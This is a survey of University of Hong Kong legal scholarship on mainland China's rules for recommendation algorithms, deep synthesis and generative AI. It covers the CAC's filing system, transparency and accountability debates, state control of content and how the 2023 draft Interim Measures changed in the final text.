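# University of Hong Kong legal scholarship on mainland China's algorithm and generative AI rules

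## The centre, the scholars and the Chinese rules they study

Since 1 March 2022, mainland China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, posts or products a user sees next. Rules on deep synthesis, meaning software that generates or alters text, images, audio or video, took effect on 10 January 2023, and rules on generative AI services for the public followed on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led on all three. Several legal scholars at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) have written in English about these rules or the problems behind them. They mostly ask whether the law holds companies accountable for what their algorithms do, and how much of it is really about state control of information. They often use EU law as a comparison.

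Hong Kong is part of China but a separate legal jurisdiction, so the mainland rules do not apply there, as the law firm Tanner De Witt notes in *Artificial Intelligence*. The city also has no general AI statute. HKU's scholars are therefore studying a neighbouring legal system. Their work comes from several parts of the law faculty, and only some of it is connected to the faculty's Law and Technology Centre.

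### The Law and Technology Centre

HKU's Faculty of Law and Department of Computer Science created the Law and Technology Centre together in 2001, according to the Wikipedia article *University of Hong Kong Faculty of Law*. The centre's *About* page describes its work as public service and research, both where information technology and law overlap. When that page was written, a committee ran the centre under two co-directors, one from each department.

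The centre's public service has mostly consisted of putting Hong Kong law online for free. It runs the Hong Kong Legal Information Institute, a database of the city's legislation and court decisions. With funding from Hong Kong's Department of Justice, it also set up the Community Legal Information Centre (CLIC), a bilingual website that explains Hong Kong law to people without legal training. In 2021 it launched a sentencing predictor for Hong Kong drug trafficking cases, which the HKU Law and Technology Centre lists under *Conferences* as "HKU AI Lawyer".

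Benjamin Chen, an associate professor of law, now directs the HKU Law and Technology Centre. Its *Administrative Team* page lists Taorui Guan and Adrian Kuenzler, who also teach in the law faculty, as his deputies. Chen's recent research is about AI in the justice system, including machine adjudication, according to his HKU Faculty of Law profile, *Prof. Benjamin Chen*. In September 2026 the centre's home page, *Shaping Law in a Digital Age*, advertised talks, seminars, an undergraduate certificate in AI and digital law and a residence programme for visiting researchers. One seminar that month covered socialist core values and AI in Chinese courts. The centre is a university research body with no regulatory powers, and the scholars below published under their own names, so their views are their own.

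### Who wrote from which post

None of the six HKU scholars discussed here was running the Law and Technology Centre when they wrote, though Haochen Sun had directed it earlier. Wayne Wei Wang had worked there as a research assistant before his doctorate. Angela Huyue Zhang and Jingxian Zeng belonged to the Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law, which the HKU Faculty of Law lists as a separate centre. Wang Menglu and Erik Shaddock held positions only in the faculty, though Shaddock spoke at one of the Law and Technology Centre's events.

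Sun is a professor of law who works on intellectual property and technology. His name appears throughout the centre's activities in 2023, but a page on the centre's own site, *Haochen Sun*, written around 2022, already described him as its former director. His faculty biography from just before spring 2023, *Prof. Haochen Sun*, describes him the same way. In 2023 he published two articles on social media algorithms, *Regulating Algorithmic Disinformation* and *The Right to Know Social Media Algorithms*. Both list him as a professor in the HKU law faculty, and the first also lists a short visiting post at Columbia Law School. Their proposals are chiefly for American law, so they apply less directly to China. He later founded a separate unit, the Programme on Artificial Intelligence and the Law, and appeared as its director at a June 2024 event, the AIH Lab's *Charting New Frontiers in AI and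 Society*.

Zhang was director of the Centre for Chinese Law when she wrote *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Zhang (2024) warns that Chinese regulators' leniency towards AI could let accidents happen before the law catches up. In her author's note, she announces her move to the University of Southern California in autumn 2024, so anything she published after the move is not strictly HKU work.

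Zeng, who is thanked in the same note for her research, was a research fellow at the Centre for Chinese Law. She wrote two guest posts for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, with Yirong Sun of New York University (not to be confused with Haochen Sun). *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* covers the draft rules on generative AI, and *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* compares that draft with the final text.

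Wang Menglu was a post-doctoral fellow in digital finance and sustainable development when the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies published her *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (2024). Most of her examples come from finance, such as credit scoring, where a lender's model can disadvantage borrowers with little data online. Her HKU Faculty of Law profile, *Dr Menglu Wang*, lists her under the Department of Law but no research centre.

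Wayne Wei Wang was a doctoral candidate in the faculty when he wrote his January 2025 paper on Chinese AI regulation, in which he favours local experiments, rules adapted to each sector and national standards introduced in stages (Wang 2025). An early page on the Law and Technology Centre's site, *Wang Wei*, lists him as a research assistant in intellectual property. By 2026 he was an assistant professor at Tongji University in Shanghai and a visiting fellow at the centre, according to platform.coop's *Wayne Wei Wang*. He has also helped to draft the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, an academic proposal for a Chinese AI statute, so he writes about future legislation as a participant in the Chinese debate as well as an observer.

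Shaddock was a doctoral student in intellectual property law and already had a master's degree from HKU, according to the HKU Faculty of Law's *Erik John Shaddock* page. His contribution to this scholarship is a conference talk.

### Three events in 2023

The HKU Law and Technology Centre held its *Regulating Social Media Algorithms* symposium over Zoom on 17 January 2023, a week after the deep synthesis rules came into force. Sun gave the welcome remarks and then a talk called "The Right to Know Algorithms", an early version of his article. Much of the first panel was about the United States. Pamela Samuelson of Berkeley spoke on mandatory disclosure of social media algorithms, and Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania on First Amendment limits on content regulation. China came up more in the second panel. Xiaodong Ding of Renmin University in Beijing presented a theory of "algorithmic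 fiduciary duty", under which whoever runs an algorithm owes its users something like the loyalty a trustee owes a beneficiary. Shaddock spoke last, on "Lessons from China's Inconsistent Approach" to recommendation algorithms, the only one of the eight talks with China in its title.

The two centres jointly organised a workshop, *Technological Platforms and National Security in Hong Kong*, on 25 August 2023, ten days after the generative AI rules took effect. The programme lists Zhang as speaking on data security in relations between China and the United States. Marcelo Thompson, then an assistant professor in the faculty, presented interim findings from a project on how platforms and governments set standards. Other speakers covered national security prosecutions for online speech in Hong Kong and the mainland's social credit system. The workshop is good evidence that people in the two centres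 worked together, but weaker evidence that they did joint research on the CAC's algorithm rules, since none of the talks was announced as being about those rules.

Zhang chaired the Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law's *Regulating Generative Artificial Intelligence Conference* on 14 and 15 December 2023. The first day covered content moderation, data security, intellectual property and ethics, mostly under Chinese law. Thompson sat on the ethics panel. The second day covered the EU, the United States and Japan, as well as international cooperation.

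The speakers included staff from ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Huawei and the research institutes of Tencent and Alibaba, four months after the generative AI rules had begun to bind companies like theirs. Ke Xu, a Beijing law professor who had helped to draft internet rules for the regulator, also spoke, but no serving CAC official was on the programme. The organisers therefore had unusually good access to the companies' side of the story, and this scholarship will probably explain the companies' difficulties more clearly than the regulator's reasoning.

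In April 2024, as a follow-up to the conference, Zhang and Linghan Zhang of the China University of Political Science and Law hosted an online dialogue on whether the EU's AI Act would shape Chinese legislation. It was part of a series that the Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law wrote up on its website.

### The rules, their rank and the CAC

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has traced how China makes its AI rules, begins his account with recommendation algorithms, a use of AI that international debate often overlooks. The table lists the three instruments, with the short names used in the following sections, and the registry that grew out of the first. Its descriptions of purpose draw on a 2026 practitioners' overview, Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

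| | Date | Issuing bodies | Services covered | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation Provisions** | Issued 31 December 2021; in force 1 March 2022 | CAC; State Administration for Market Regulation; Ministry of Public Security; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Online services that use algorithms to select, rank or schedule, from video feeds to delivery work | Stop hidden manipulation of opinion and behaviour; let users turn personalisation off |
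| **Deep Synthesis Provisions** | Published December 2022; in force 10 January 2023 | CAC; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Public Security | Services that generate or alter text, images, audio or video by algorithm | Curb false information and impersonation |
| **Interim Measures** | Issued July 2023; in force 15 August 2023 | CAC and six other agencies | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China | Keep unlawful content and data out of generative AI while encouraging the industry |
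| **Algorithm filing registry** | Filing duty in force since 1 March 2022, under the Recommendation Provisions | CAC runs it | Services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" | Give the CAC information about algorithms, part of which it publishes |

The phrase in the last row is the legal test for who must file. It covers services that can sway public debate or move people to act together. Such services must also undergo a security assessment. Providers of generative AI for the public face a second, more demanding procedure, the generative AI filing.

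Sun and Zeng list the six agencies that joined the CAC in issuing the Interim Measures: the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, the ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. The market regulator, which had co-signed the Recommendation Provisions, is not on the list.

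Sources disagree by a few days on when the agencies issued two of the instruments. Wang Menglu dates the Recommendation Provisions to 31 December 2021, while China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services (2022)* gives 4 January 2022. Sun and Zeng date the Interim Measures to 10 July 2023, while the Shanghai lawyers Cai and Zhu give 13 July in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on Generative AI Services* (2023). These look like gaps between signing a rule and publishing it, and nobody disputes when the duties began.

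All three instruments are departmental rules, the form of law that ministries and similar bodies make. They rank below the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, which in turn rank below the statutes of the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee. These levels are often confused in English-language writing. Sun and Zeng, for example, call the Interim Measures an "administrative regulation", which in Chinese legal usage would place them one level too high.

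A departmental rule binds the companies it covers, but it relies on higher-ranking statutes. Here these are mainly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which also governs automated decisions about individuals. For example, the Interim Measures give providers "online information security obligations", but the Cybersecurity Law specifies what those obligations are.

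China had no single AI statute in 2026. Legal 500 reports that the National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but nobody had published an official draft. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI. The article requires the state to support innovation and strengthen ethics and security supervision, but it places no detailed duties on companies. Ministries have kept adding narrow rules, including one on labelling AI-generated content in 2025 and one on AI companions in July 2026.

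That leaves the CAC with much of the practical power. It drafts most of the AI rules, runs the filing and security assessment procedures, and coordinates enforcement online. The same organisation also serves as the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and in 2021 it joined the Party's Publicity Department and other bodies in issuing a three-year plan for governing algorithms. Other authorities handle some specific problems, such as the market regulator for unfair pricing by algorithm and the police for fraud with deepfakes. But the CAC enforces the filing requirements, and it is doing so more actively. In April 2026 it began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, with failure to complete the required filings among its targets, and in June it opened a platform where the public can report violations.

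## Accountability: who may learn how an algorithm works

People who call for transparent algorithms may want a company to explain itself to a regulator, to the public, or to the individual whom the algorithm affects. A company can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. A video app can give the CAC a long technical file and tell its users nothing, and a well-written public explainer doesn't tell a loan applicant why a model rejected her. The Recommendation Provisions require some disclosure to each audience, but far more to the regulator than to anyone else. Algorithmic accountability also goes beyond disclosure, since whoever runs the algorithm must justify it and bear consequences for the harm it does.

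### Users, workers and shoppers

Under Article 16, a provider must tell users clearly that it uses recommendation algorithms. It must also publish the algorithms' "basic principles, purposes, and main operating mechanisms" in an appropriate manner. The article does not define "appropriate", so a company could probably comply with a few vague sentences saying that it shows people more of what they already enjoy.

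Article 17 is more concrete and requires providers to let users see results that ignore their personal characteristics or switch recommendations off. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags the service has attached to them, such as an interest in football. If an algorithm significantly affects a user's rights and interests, the provider must explain it and take responsibility. Sun notes that many big platforms had an off switch by mid-March 2022, about two weeks after the rules took effect. That was fast, but providing an off switch is also the easiest of these duties to meet and to check.

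Control over tags helps users less than it might seem. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Helen Toner of Georgetown University explained why, using the example of Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app and the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Tags are only a small part of how Douyin picks the next video. What people watch, for how long, whom they follow and what they click matter at least as much, and it is hard to present all that in a form anyone could use. TikTok already let users download their data, but in practice they got a spreadsheet with thousands of rows. Toner expected that users' only real choice would be to turn personalisation off, and that few would want to, because the recommendations are the main reason to use the app. She was writing about the August 2021 draft, which would also have let users edit their tags, an option the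 final text dropped.

Article 20 protects people whose work an algorithm schedules, such as food delivery riders. Platforms must respect these workers' rights to pay and rest when designing the systems that assign orders and set working hours. The rule followed a public outcry, which *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) treats as a case study in what influences Chinese regulators. Wang Menglu cites research by a Beijing legal aid group, which found that platforms had used the shortest delivery time as the benchmark for riders instead of a reasonable one.

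Article 21 forbids unreasonable price differences based on a shopper's habits or preferences. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, describes the practice behind the rule, in which platforms charged more to returning customers, owners of expensive phones and people whose purchases suggested a large budget.

Both articles regulate what the algorithm does to people, but neither entitles a rider to see the formula behind her deadline or a shopper to see the price another customer was shown. Without that information, people may not notice a violation, so these protections depend heavily on the regulator looking for violations.

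### Douyin goes through algorithm filing

The regulator learns how algorithms work mainly through algorithm filing under Article 24, which applies to services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity. For this test, Wang points to 2018 rules on security assessments, which consider the type of service and the number of users. Those rules list short video, so an app as large as Douyin clearly has to file.

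A provider has ten working days after launching its service to file its algorithm, and ten working days to report any later change. Wang presents filing as a way for regulators to judge an algorithm's risk before companies use it. This overstates what filing does for recommendation algorithms, because the deadline falls after the launch. Douyin, for example, had been running for years when the duty began.

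The company submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. If the file is complete, the authorities have 30 working days to register it and issue a number, which the app must display. A filing number therefore shows that the company submitted a complete file, not that the CAC tested the algorithm and found it safe.

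The security assessment is a separate duty under Article 27, and Article 28 requires companies to keep logs and give inspectors technical and data support. So the CAC can ask for much more than the original file. Outsiders can't easily judge how often it does so or how well its staff understand what they get.

The public sees only a small part of what companies file. On 12 August 2022 the CAC published its first batch of 30 filed algorithms, including Douyin's. Douyin's entry explained that the system works out users' interests from signals such as clicks, comments and likes. Most users could have guessed this, and the entry did not give the weight of each signal. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found that the full details of the registry were not public, so its researchers had to study the online instruction manual for companies, which shows what information the CAC requests.

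The CAC has published more batches since then, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions extended the registry to services that generate content. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the registry as a tool that grew into a cornerstone of Chinese AI regulation. It may well deserve that description for the overview it gives the regulator, but the public learns little from it, partly because each registered company drafts its own public text.

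### Sun's case against algorithmic secrecy

Trade secret law gives companies a legal reason to disclose so little about their algorithms. In *The Right to Know Social Media Algorithms*, Haochen Sun argues that this law is a major obstacle to accountability. He bases this on American law, which protects information as a trade secret if it has independent economic value and is not generally known, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

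Social media algorithms are easily valuable enough to qualify as trade secrets. Sun cites figures that attribute 70% of viewing time on YouTube in 2018, and perhaps 95% on TikTok, to recommendations. Patents suit companies less well because an applicant must publish the invention and wait about two years, by which time the algorithm has changed. Trade secret protection lasts for as long as the company keeps the algorithm secret, which gives platforms an incentive to explain as little as possible.

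Sun thinks the exceptions for whistleblowers work badly here because automated systems leave fewer employees who know how they work. Outsiders can see what an algorithm recommends but can rarely reconstruct why. An old version may also stay hidden long after it has lost its commercial value.

His answer is a new legal right for the public to know how these algorithms work. He derives it from freedom of information law and rests it on three public interests:

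- **Democratic participation.** Citizens need information to check those who hold power, and algorithms now decide much of the news they see.
- **Public safety.** After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, the US Congress made industrial plants report the toxic chemicals they release. Sun sees a similar need when an app promotes dangerous stunts to children.
- **Social equality.** People cannot challenge discrimination, or claim services meant for them, if nobody tells them what is going on.

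The chemicals law is probably Sun's best precedent, because it makes private companies disclose information to the public. But a right to know can also produce plenty of data that few people can interpret. As Sun acknowledges, companies had to report how much of each pollutant they released but not how toxic it was or how far it spread.

Sun argues that this right should override trade secret protection. Property in an algorithm, he says, carries a duty to disclose because platforms perform public functions such as organising debate. He also relies on a California case in which the court rejected Apple's claim that there could be no public interest in its trade secrets. But that case was about publishing leaked information. Making a company reveal a secret goes much further than letting a journalist print one, so establishing this duty would require new legislation more than precedent.

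Sun would require "proportionate disclosure". Companies would have to describe their algorithms in plain language, including how they select content and use personal data, while keeping individual users' data private. They would not have to hand over complete source code. Courts could review whether a regulator had demanded too much or too little. Users could sue only as a group, because the right protects public interests and Sun wants to spare companies many individual cases.

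Sun's article uses China mainly as evidence that lawmakers can require such things. He cites Article 16 as an example of transparency and again as an example of intelligibility, meaning that ordinary people can understand the disclosure. The second use is a stretch, because he writes that platforms must "publish and explain" their basic principles, but the wording he quotes from Article 16 only covers publishing. He also notes that the Chinese rules cover providers of recommendation services in general, while a 2018 French law on election disinformation has a threshold of five million monthly users.

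### A review panel for disinformation

*Regulating Algorithmic Disinformation* proposes an institution to apply these principles, again in the United States. Sun proposes that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appoint panels, each with seven social media users and three experts: a journalist, a computer scientist and a lawyer. Every two years, the panels would question companies with more than 30 million American users about algorithms that create, spread or police disinformation. The panels would recommend changes, and the FCC could penalise companies that ignored recommendations the FCC had approved.

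Sun says the proposal draws on the merits of French and Chinese law. He uses China's Article 16, which lists what platforms should publish, as one description of intelligibility, and he approves of the Chinese rules having penalties. France's regulator could only issue recommendations and criticise companies in its reports. Chinese authorities can issue warnings and order corrections, and in serious cases suspend a service's updates and fine the company between RMB 10,000 and RMB 100,000.

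He approves of giving platforms a chance to correct mistakes before a fine, since recommendation systems change constantly and a platform cannot know everything its algorithm is promoting. He also finds gaps. Article 14 bans providers from using algorithms to create fake accounts, likes or shares, but leaves unclear what happens when somebody else runs the bots. For breaches of the duties on illegal content and mainstream values, Article 32 refers to other rules, so a platform cannot tell from it whether it will get time to fix the problem. His most serious criticism is that the duties to promote mainstream values may severely restrict free speech.

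The panels would let ordinary users cross-examine a company, which Chinese filing does not. Sun does not really address whether unpaid volunteers could question the engineers and lawyers of a company like Meta effectively. He is also inconsistent about the FCC's powers. In this article he says it already has the authority to make such rules, but in the other he wants Congress to delegate that power by law first.

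Shaddock discussed a similar topic in his January 2023 talk on China's "inconsistent approach". The HKU Law and Technology Centre lists the title without a summary, so it is unclear which inconsistency he meant.

### Wang Menglu on decisions about individuals

Wang looks for gaps in the rules where automated decisions can have serious consequences, such as a refused loan, rather than where they usually matter little, such as a bad video recommendation. Her main text is Article 24 of the PIPL (not the filing article of the same number), which requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results fair. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can demand an explanation and can object if a machine alone made it.

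Wang criticizes the article because it does not entitle the person to give her side or to have the decision reviewed by a human with the authority to change it. Chinese law also does not specify how detailed an explanation must be or when an effect counts as significant. A lender could reply that the applicant's credit score was too low, and it would be hard to prove that this was not an explanation.

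Wang also thinks the article is too strict on companies in that, unlike European data protection law, it makes no exceptions for automated decisions that a contract requires or that the customer has agreed to. So the article creates uncertainty for companies and still gives individuals no proper appeal.

Stricter rules on sensitive data do not solve the problem either. A model that is not given a borrower's health or ethnicity may infer them from other data, and removing useful data can make its predictions less accurate. Full transparency also has drawbacks. If a lender published its full scoring formula, applicants could adjust their behaviour to fit it, competitors could copy it, and most borrowers still would not understand it.

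Going to court is also difficult, because the injured person has to prove that the algorithm caused her loss and the company holds the evidence. Wang cites research on Chinese employment discrimination cases in which 34% of plaintiffs lost because they could not prove that their identity was the cause of the unfair treatment. Those cases mostly concerned human decisions, and algorithms can only make the proof harder. Compensation is often too small to justify the effort. The one lawsuit over a recommendation algorithm that she discusses was between the video company iQIYI and ByteDance. The court held that a platform which recommends videos has a higher duty of care over its users' infringements. The precedent is useful, but a lawsuit between two large companies is weak evidence of an ordinary user's chances.

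Wang is much less impressed by the fines than Sun is. She considers RMB 100,000 (about US$15,000 at 2021 exchange rates) too little to deter a company with huge revenues, and she is surely right. The PIPL allows fines of up to RMB 50 million, 500 times as much, or 5% of the previous year's turnover, but only for breaches of that law.

The maximum fine is low because Chinese law caps the fines ministries can set in their own rules. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University pointed out in the DigiChina collection that this cap had long been RMB 30,000, the maximum in the 2021 draft. The State Council raised the usual cap to RMB 100,000 late that year, and the final Provisions set their maximum fine at that amount. The substantial fines Wang calls for would therefore probably require a higher-ranking law, not just a revision by the CAC.

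Her other remedies are more detailed:

| Problem | Wang's remedy |
|---|---|
| Biased or poor data | Quality requirements for training and testing data |
| Vague transparency duties | A standard disclosure template covering an algorithm's purpose, data, logic and likely effects |
| Trade secrets | Independent auditors with access to high-risk systems, who would check them before use and after major changes |
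| Proof in court | Put the burden of proof on whoever designs or runs the algorithm |
| Weak individual claimants | A non-profit body that can sue for groups of victims |

The audits look like the most promising of these, because an auditor can examine a model without revealing it to competitors. This addresses much of Sun's worry about trade secrets, though the public would have to trust the auditor. China has moved some way in this direction with rules on personal information audits. Wang discusses the August 2023 draft, which covers the fairness of automated decisions. The final version took effect in May 2025, but it lets companies do routine audits themselves, which is weaker than the independent check she wants for high-risk systems.

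Wang's proposal to shift the burden of proof would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the PIPL already makes a company liable for harm from its handling of personal data unless it proves it was not at fault. The victim must still connect her loss to the algorithm, so the proposal would help most if it also covered causation.

### What enforcement changed, and whom it left out

From November 2024 to February 2025, the CAC and three other agencies ran a campaign against common algorithm problems on online platforms. Its targets included feeds that trap people in narrow interests, manipulated rankings, unsafe pressure on delivery riders and price discrimination against regular customers. The Recommendation Provisions had already covered nearly all of these problems in 2022. The agencies still needed a campaign almost three years later, which suggests that filing and general duties had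 not done enough, as one would expect from Wang's criticism.

The campaign was more specific than the Provisions. For example, it told delivery platforms to publish their rules for estimating delivery times, calculating fees and planning routes, which Article 20 had not done. In 2025 the CAC followed up by pressing large content platforms to explain their recommendation systems. That spring Douyin opened a public website with a much fuller account than its 2022 registry entry. According to the site, the system predicts how likely a user is to take various actions and scores videos accordingly. It now hardly relies on tags, which supports Toner's doubts about the right to delete them.

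This is decent evidence for Sun's idea of proportionate disclosure, since Douyin could explain the general method without publishing its code. It also suggests that small fines matter less than Wang implies when the regulator can pressure a company in other ways. But a campaign depends on the regulator's priorities. Riders and users cannot start one, and they cannot independently check whether what a platform publishes is true.

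Jian Xu, a media scholar at Deakin University in Australia, raises a more basic objection in *Opening the 'black box' of algorithms* (2024). Xu argues that the transparency Chinese regulators promote applies to platforms and industry, not to the algorithms that government uses for its own decisions. Creemers had made a similar point about the 2021 draft, which he saw as part of a trend in Chinese law towards protecting people as consumers and employees without giving them strong enforceable rights against the state.

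The objection is correct about the Recommendation Provisions, which cover only internet information services, and the 2024 campaign did not widen them. It does not refute Sun, who cites China only for its rules on platforms, but it does show that the two ideas of transparency developed differently. Sun starts from the citizen's right to information from the government and extends it to powerful companies, whereas the Chinese rules were written for companies and do not cover the government.

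Wang's article mentions, without pursuing the point, that Chinese courts have tested systems that review evidence, suggest how to try a case and check whether a judgment is consistent with earlier ones. A litigant who suspects that such a system influenced the judge cannot use Article 17 to demand an explanation, because a court deciding a case is not an internet information service.

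## State control and support for industry

The Recommendation Provisions require platforms to use their algorithms to promote mainstream values, meaning those the Communist Party approves of. Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* gives an early example of what worried the authorities. In April 2018, app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, for circulating inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its algorithms, which had picked videos by popularity and users' preferences, regardless of quality or truth. The authorities made the company add human oversight and bring its content into line with socialist values.

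Zhang thinks fear of losing control over public debate is the main reason China regulated AI so early. She also argues that its generative AI rules mostly help the companies they cover. Both claims can be true because the rules are largely strict about political content and relaxed about most other things.

### Labels, identity checks and political content

Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) (the Deep Synthesis Provisions) requires services to keep to the "correct political direction". Providers must check users' real identities, for example through a phone or ID card number, and may not let unverified users publish. They must review what users enter and what the system generates, and report illegal or "negative" content. App stores must check that a service has completed its security assessment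 and filing.

Under the labelling rules, providers must attach a technical mark to everything users generate or edit, and add a conspicuous label where the result could mislead people, as with a cloned voice, a swapped face or a chatbot that writes like a person. Nobody may remove the mark or the label. Anyone who edits another person's face or voice also needs that person's consent. These duties protect people from fraud and impersonation, but the identity checks also help the police find whoever made a satirical video of an official, so the clauses are hard to sort into protection and control.

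The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) add a duty to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban content such as incitement to overturn the socialist system. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, even though the user writes the prompt. Sun and Zeng note that a provider is less directly connected to such content than an ordinary author is, so the extent of this responsibility is unclear.

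Article 20 allows the CAC to have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. By February 2023 the authorities had already told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. Blocking keeps out uncensored chatbots and shields Chinese companies from some foreign competition, though ChatGPT did not accept registrations from China anyway.

### From training data to public launch

The Interim Measures do not apply to a Beijing start-up while it is only researching and developing a chatbot on its own model. Once it offers the chatbot to the public, it becomes responsible for how it trained the model. It needs data from lawful sources, consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and clear rules for the staff who label the data.

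A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, names more than 30 risks, according to the introduction to the translation by CSET, a Georgetown research centre. Some, such as bias and copyright infringement, are familiar in other countries, while others concern answers about China's political system and history. Developers have to filter out illegal content at several stages, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

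The start-up then normally completes an algorithm filing, which is mostly a formality, and a generative AI filing, which is much harder. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, describes the generative AI filing based on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it between April and June 2024. The company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement and labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial internet regulator test accounts.

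Officials, or possibly outside agencies working for them, test the chatbot before launch. If they dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. A company cannot formally fail, but the retesting can go on for a long time. The lawyers all expected the main concern to be content, including political content.

The Interim Measures contain little of this. Article 17 requires a security assessment and refers to the 2022 algorithm filing procedure, under which companies file after launch. The CAC developed the tougher procedure through practice, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that formal law might follow later. The two filings still existed in 2026, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

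After launch, the start-up has to label output, handle complaints and display its filing number. If it discovers illegal output, it must stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It also stays in contact with the CAC, much as social media platforms do.

A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local internet regulator, which is easier than completing the full filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so filings grew by about 26% and registrations by about 60%.

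Zhang and Sheehan disagree about how strict the system is. Zhang, relying on interviews in Hong Kong in December 2023, wrote that many companies now only had to register their security assessments locally rather than obtain a licence. Sheehan found that regulators treated filing more like licensing, withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's later and more detailed interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots, while Zhang's description better fits the easier route.

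### What changed after the April 2023 draft

Zhang's argument depends heavily on how the CAC's draft changed within three months. Sun and Zeng describe the changes in an April 2024 comparison on the Future of Privacy Forum's website. The table compares the final text with the draft as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

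| | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only; explicit exemption for organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public |
| **Accuracy of output** | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
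| **Training data** | Providers can ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| **Illegal output** | Retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal, correction and a report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| **Security assessment** | Every service offered to the public | Services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity |
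| **Penalties where no statute applies** | Warning, suspension or termination, and a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 | Warning and suspension, but no termination or fine |

For companies, the changes on accuracy and data probably mattered most. Under the draft, a provider would have been in breach if its chatbot invented the date of a battle. This was nearly impossible to obey, because language models regularly make such mistakes and learn from more web text than anyone could verify. The final text requires only that providers take effective measures against these errors. Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to feedback from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from legal experts and research institutes linked to the authorities.

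Some of the changes softened the rules only slightly. The change in scope is partly a clarification, since the draft's Chinese wording could already mean only developers who serve the public. Dropping the fine matters only where no statute applies, because Article 21 keeps the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the PIPL and other statutes. Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* notes that the final text also dropped a duty to check users' real names. This made no difference to most chatbot users, because the Deep Synthesis Provisions already impose that duty and their definition covers question-and-answer systems.

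The final text narrowed the security assessment duty as well as lightening the penalties, so it is misleading for Sun and Zeng to present the assessment as a counterweight. The narrowing may make only a modest difference in practice, since Bit Wise reports, citing insiders, that regulators interpret the category of covered products broadly and may even include some meant only for businesses.

A few changes made the rules stricter. The final text covers foreign services that people in mainland China can use, and it extends to users the duty to uphold socialist values. The agencies therefore gave up very little on political content.

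### Zhang's argument that the law helps industry

Zhang argues that the Chinese state has little reason to regulate AI companies strictly because it also makes industrial policy, invests in the companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. US restrictions on chip exports and China's weak economy in 2023 gave it even less reason. Her argument explains the state's reluctance better than it predicts what the state will do. By her own account, internet companies also enjoyed strong government support before 2020 but still faced a crackdown.

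Zhang then uses the idea that law has an expressive function, which she takes mainly from the American legal scholar Richard McAdams. A law can change behaviour by showing people what the government wants and giving them a common plan to follow, even if nobody enforces a penalty. Zhang thinks this works especially well in China, where officials and judges look to their superiors' priorities when a law is unclear. A law is also a more credible signal than a speech because several agencies with different interests usually have to agree on it.

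Her example is the E-Commerce Law, whose first draft had eight detailed data protection provisions. Most of them disappeared after companies lobbied against them, and investors could see which side had won. She interprets the Interim Measures the same way. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but the final text also carried the names of the planning commission and the science and industry ministries, whose job is to promote growth. Article 3 now provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision.

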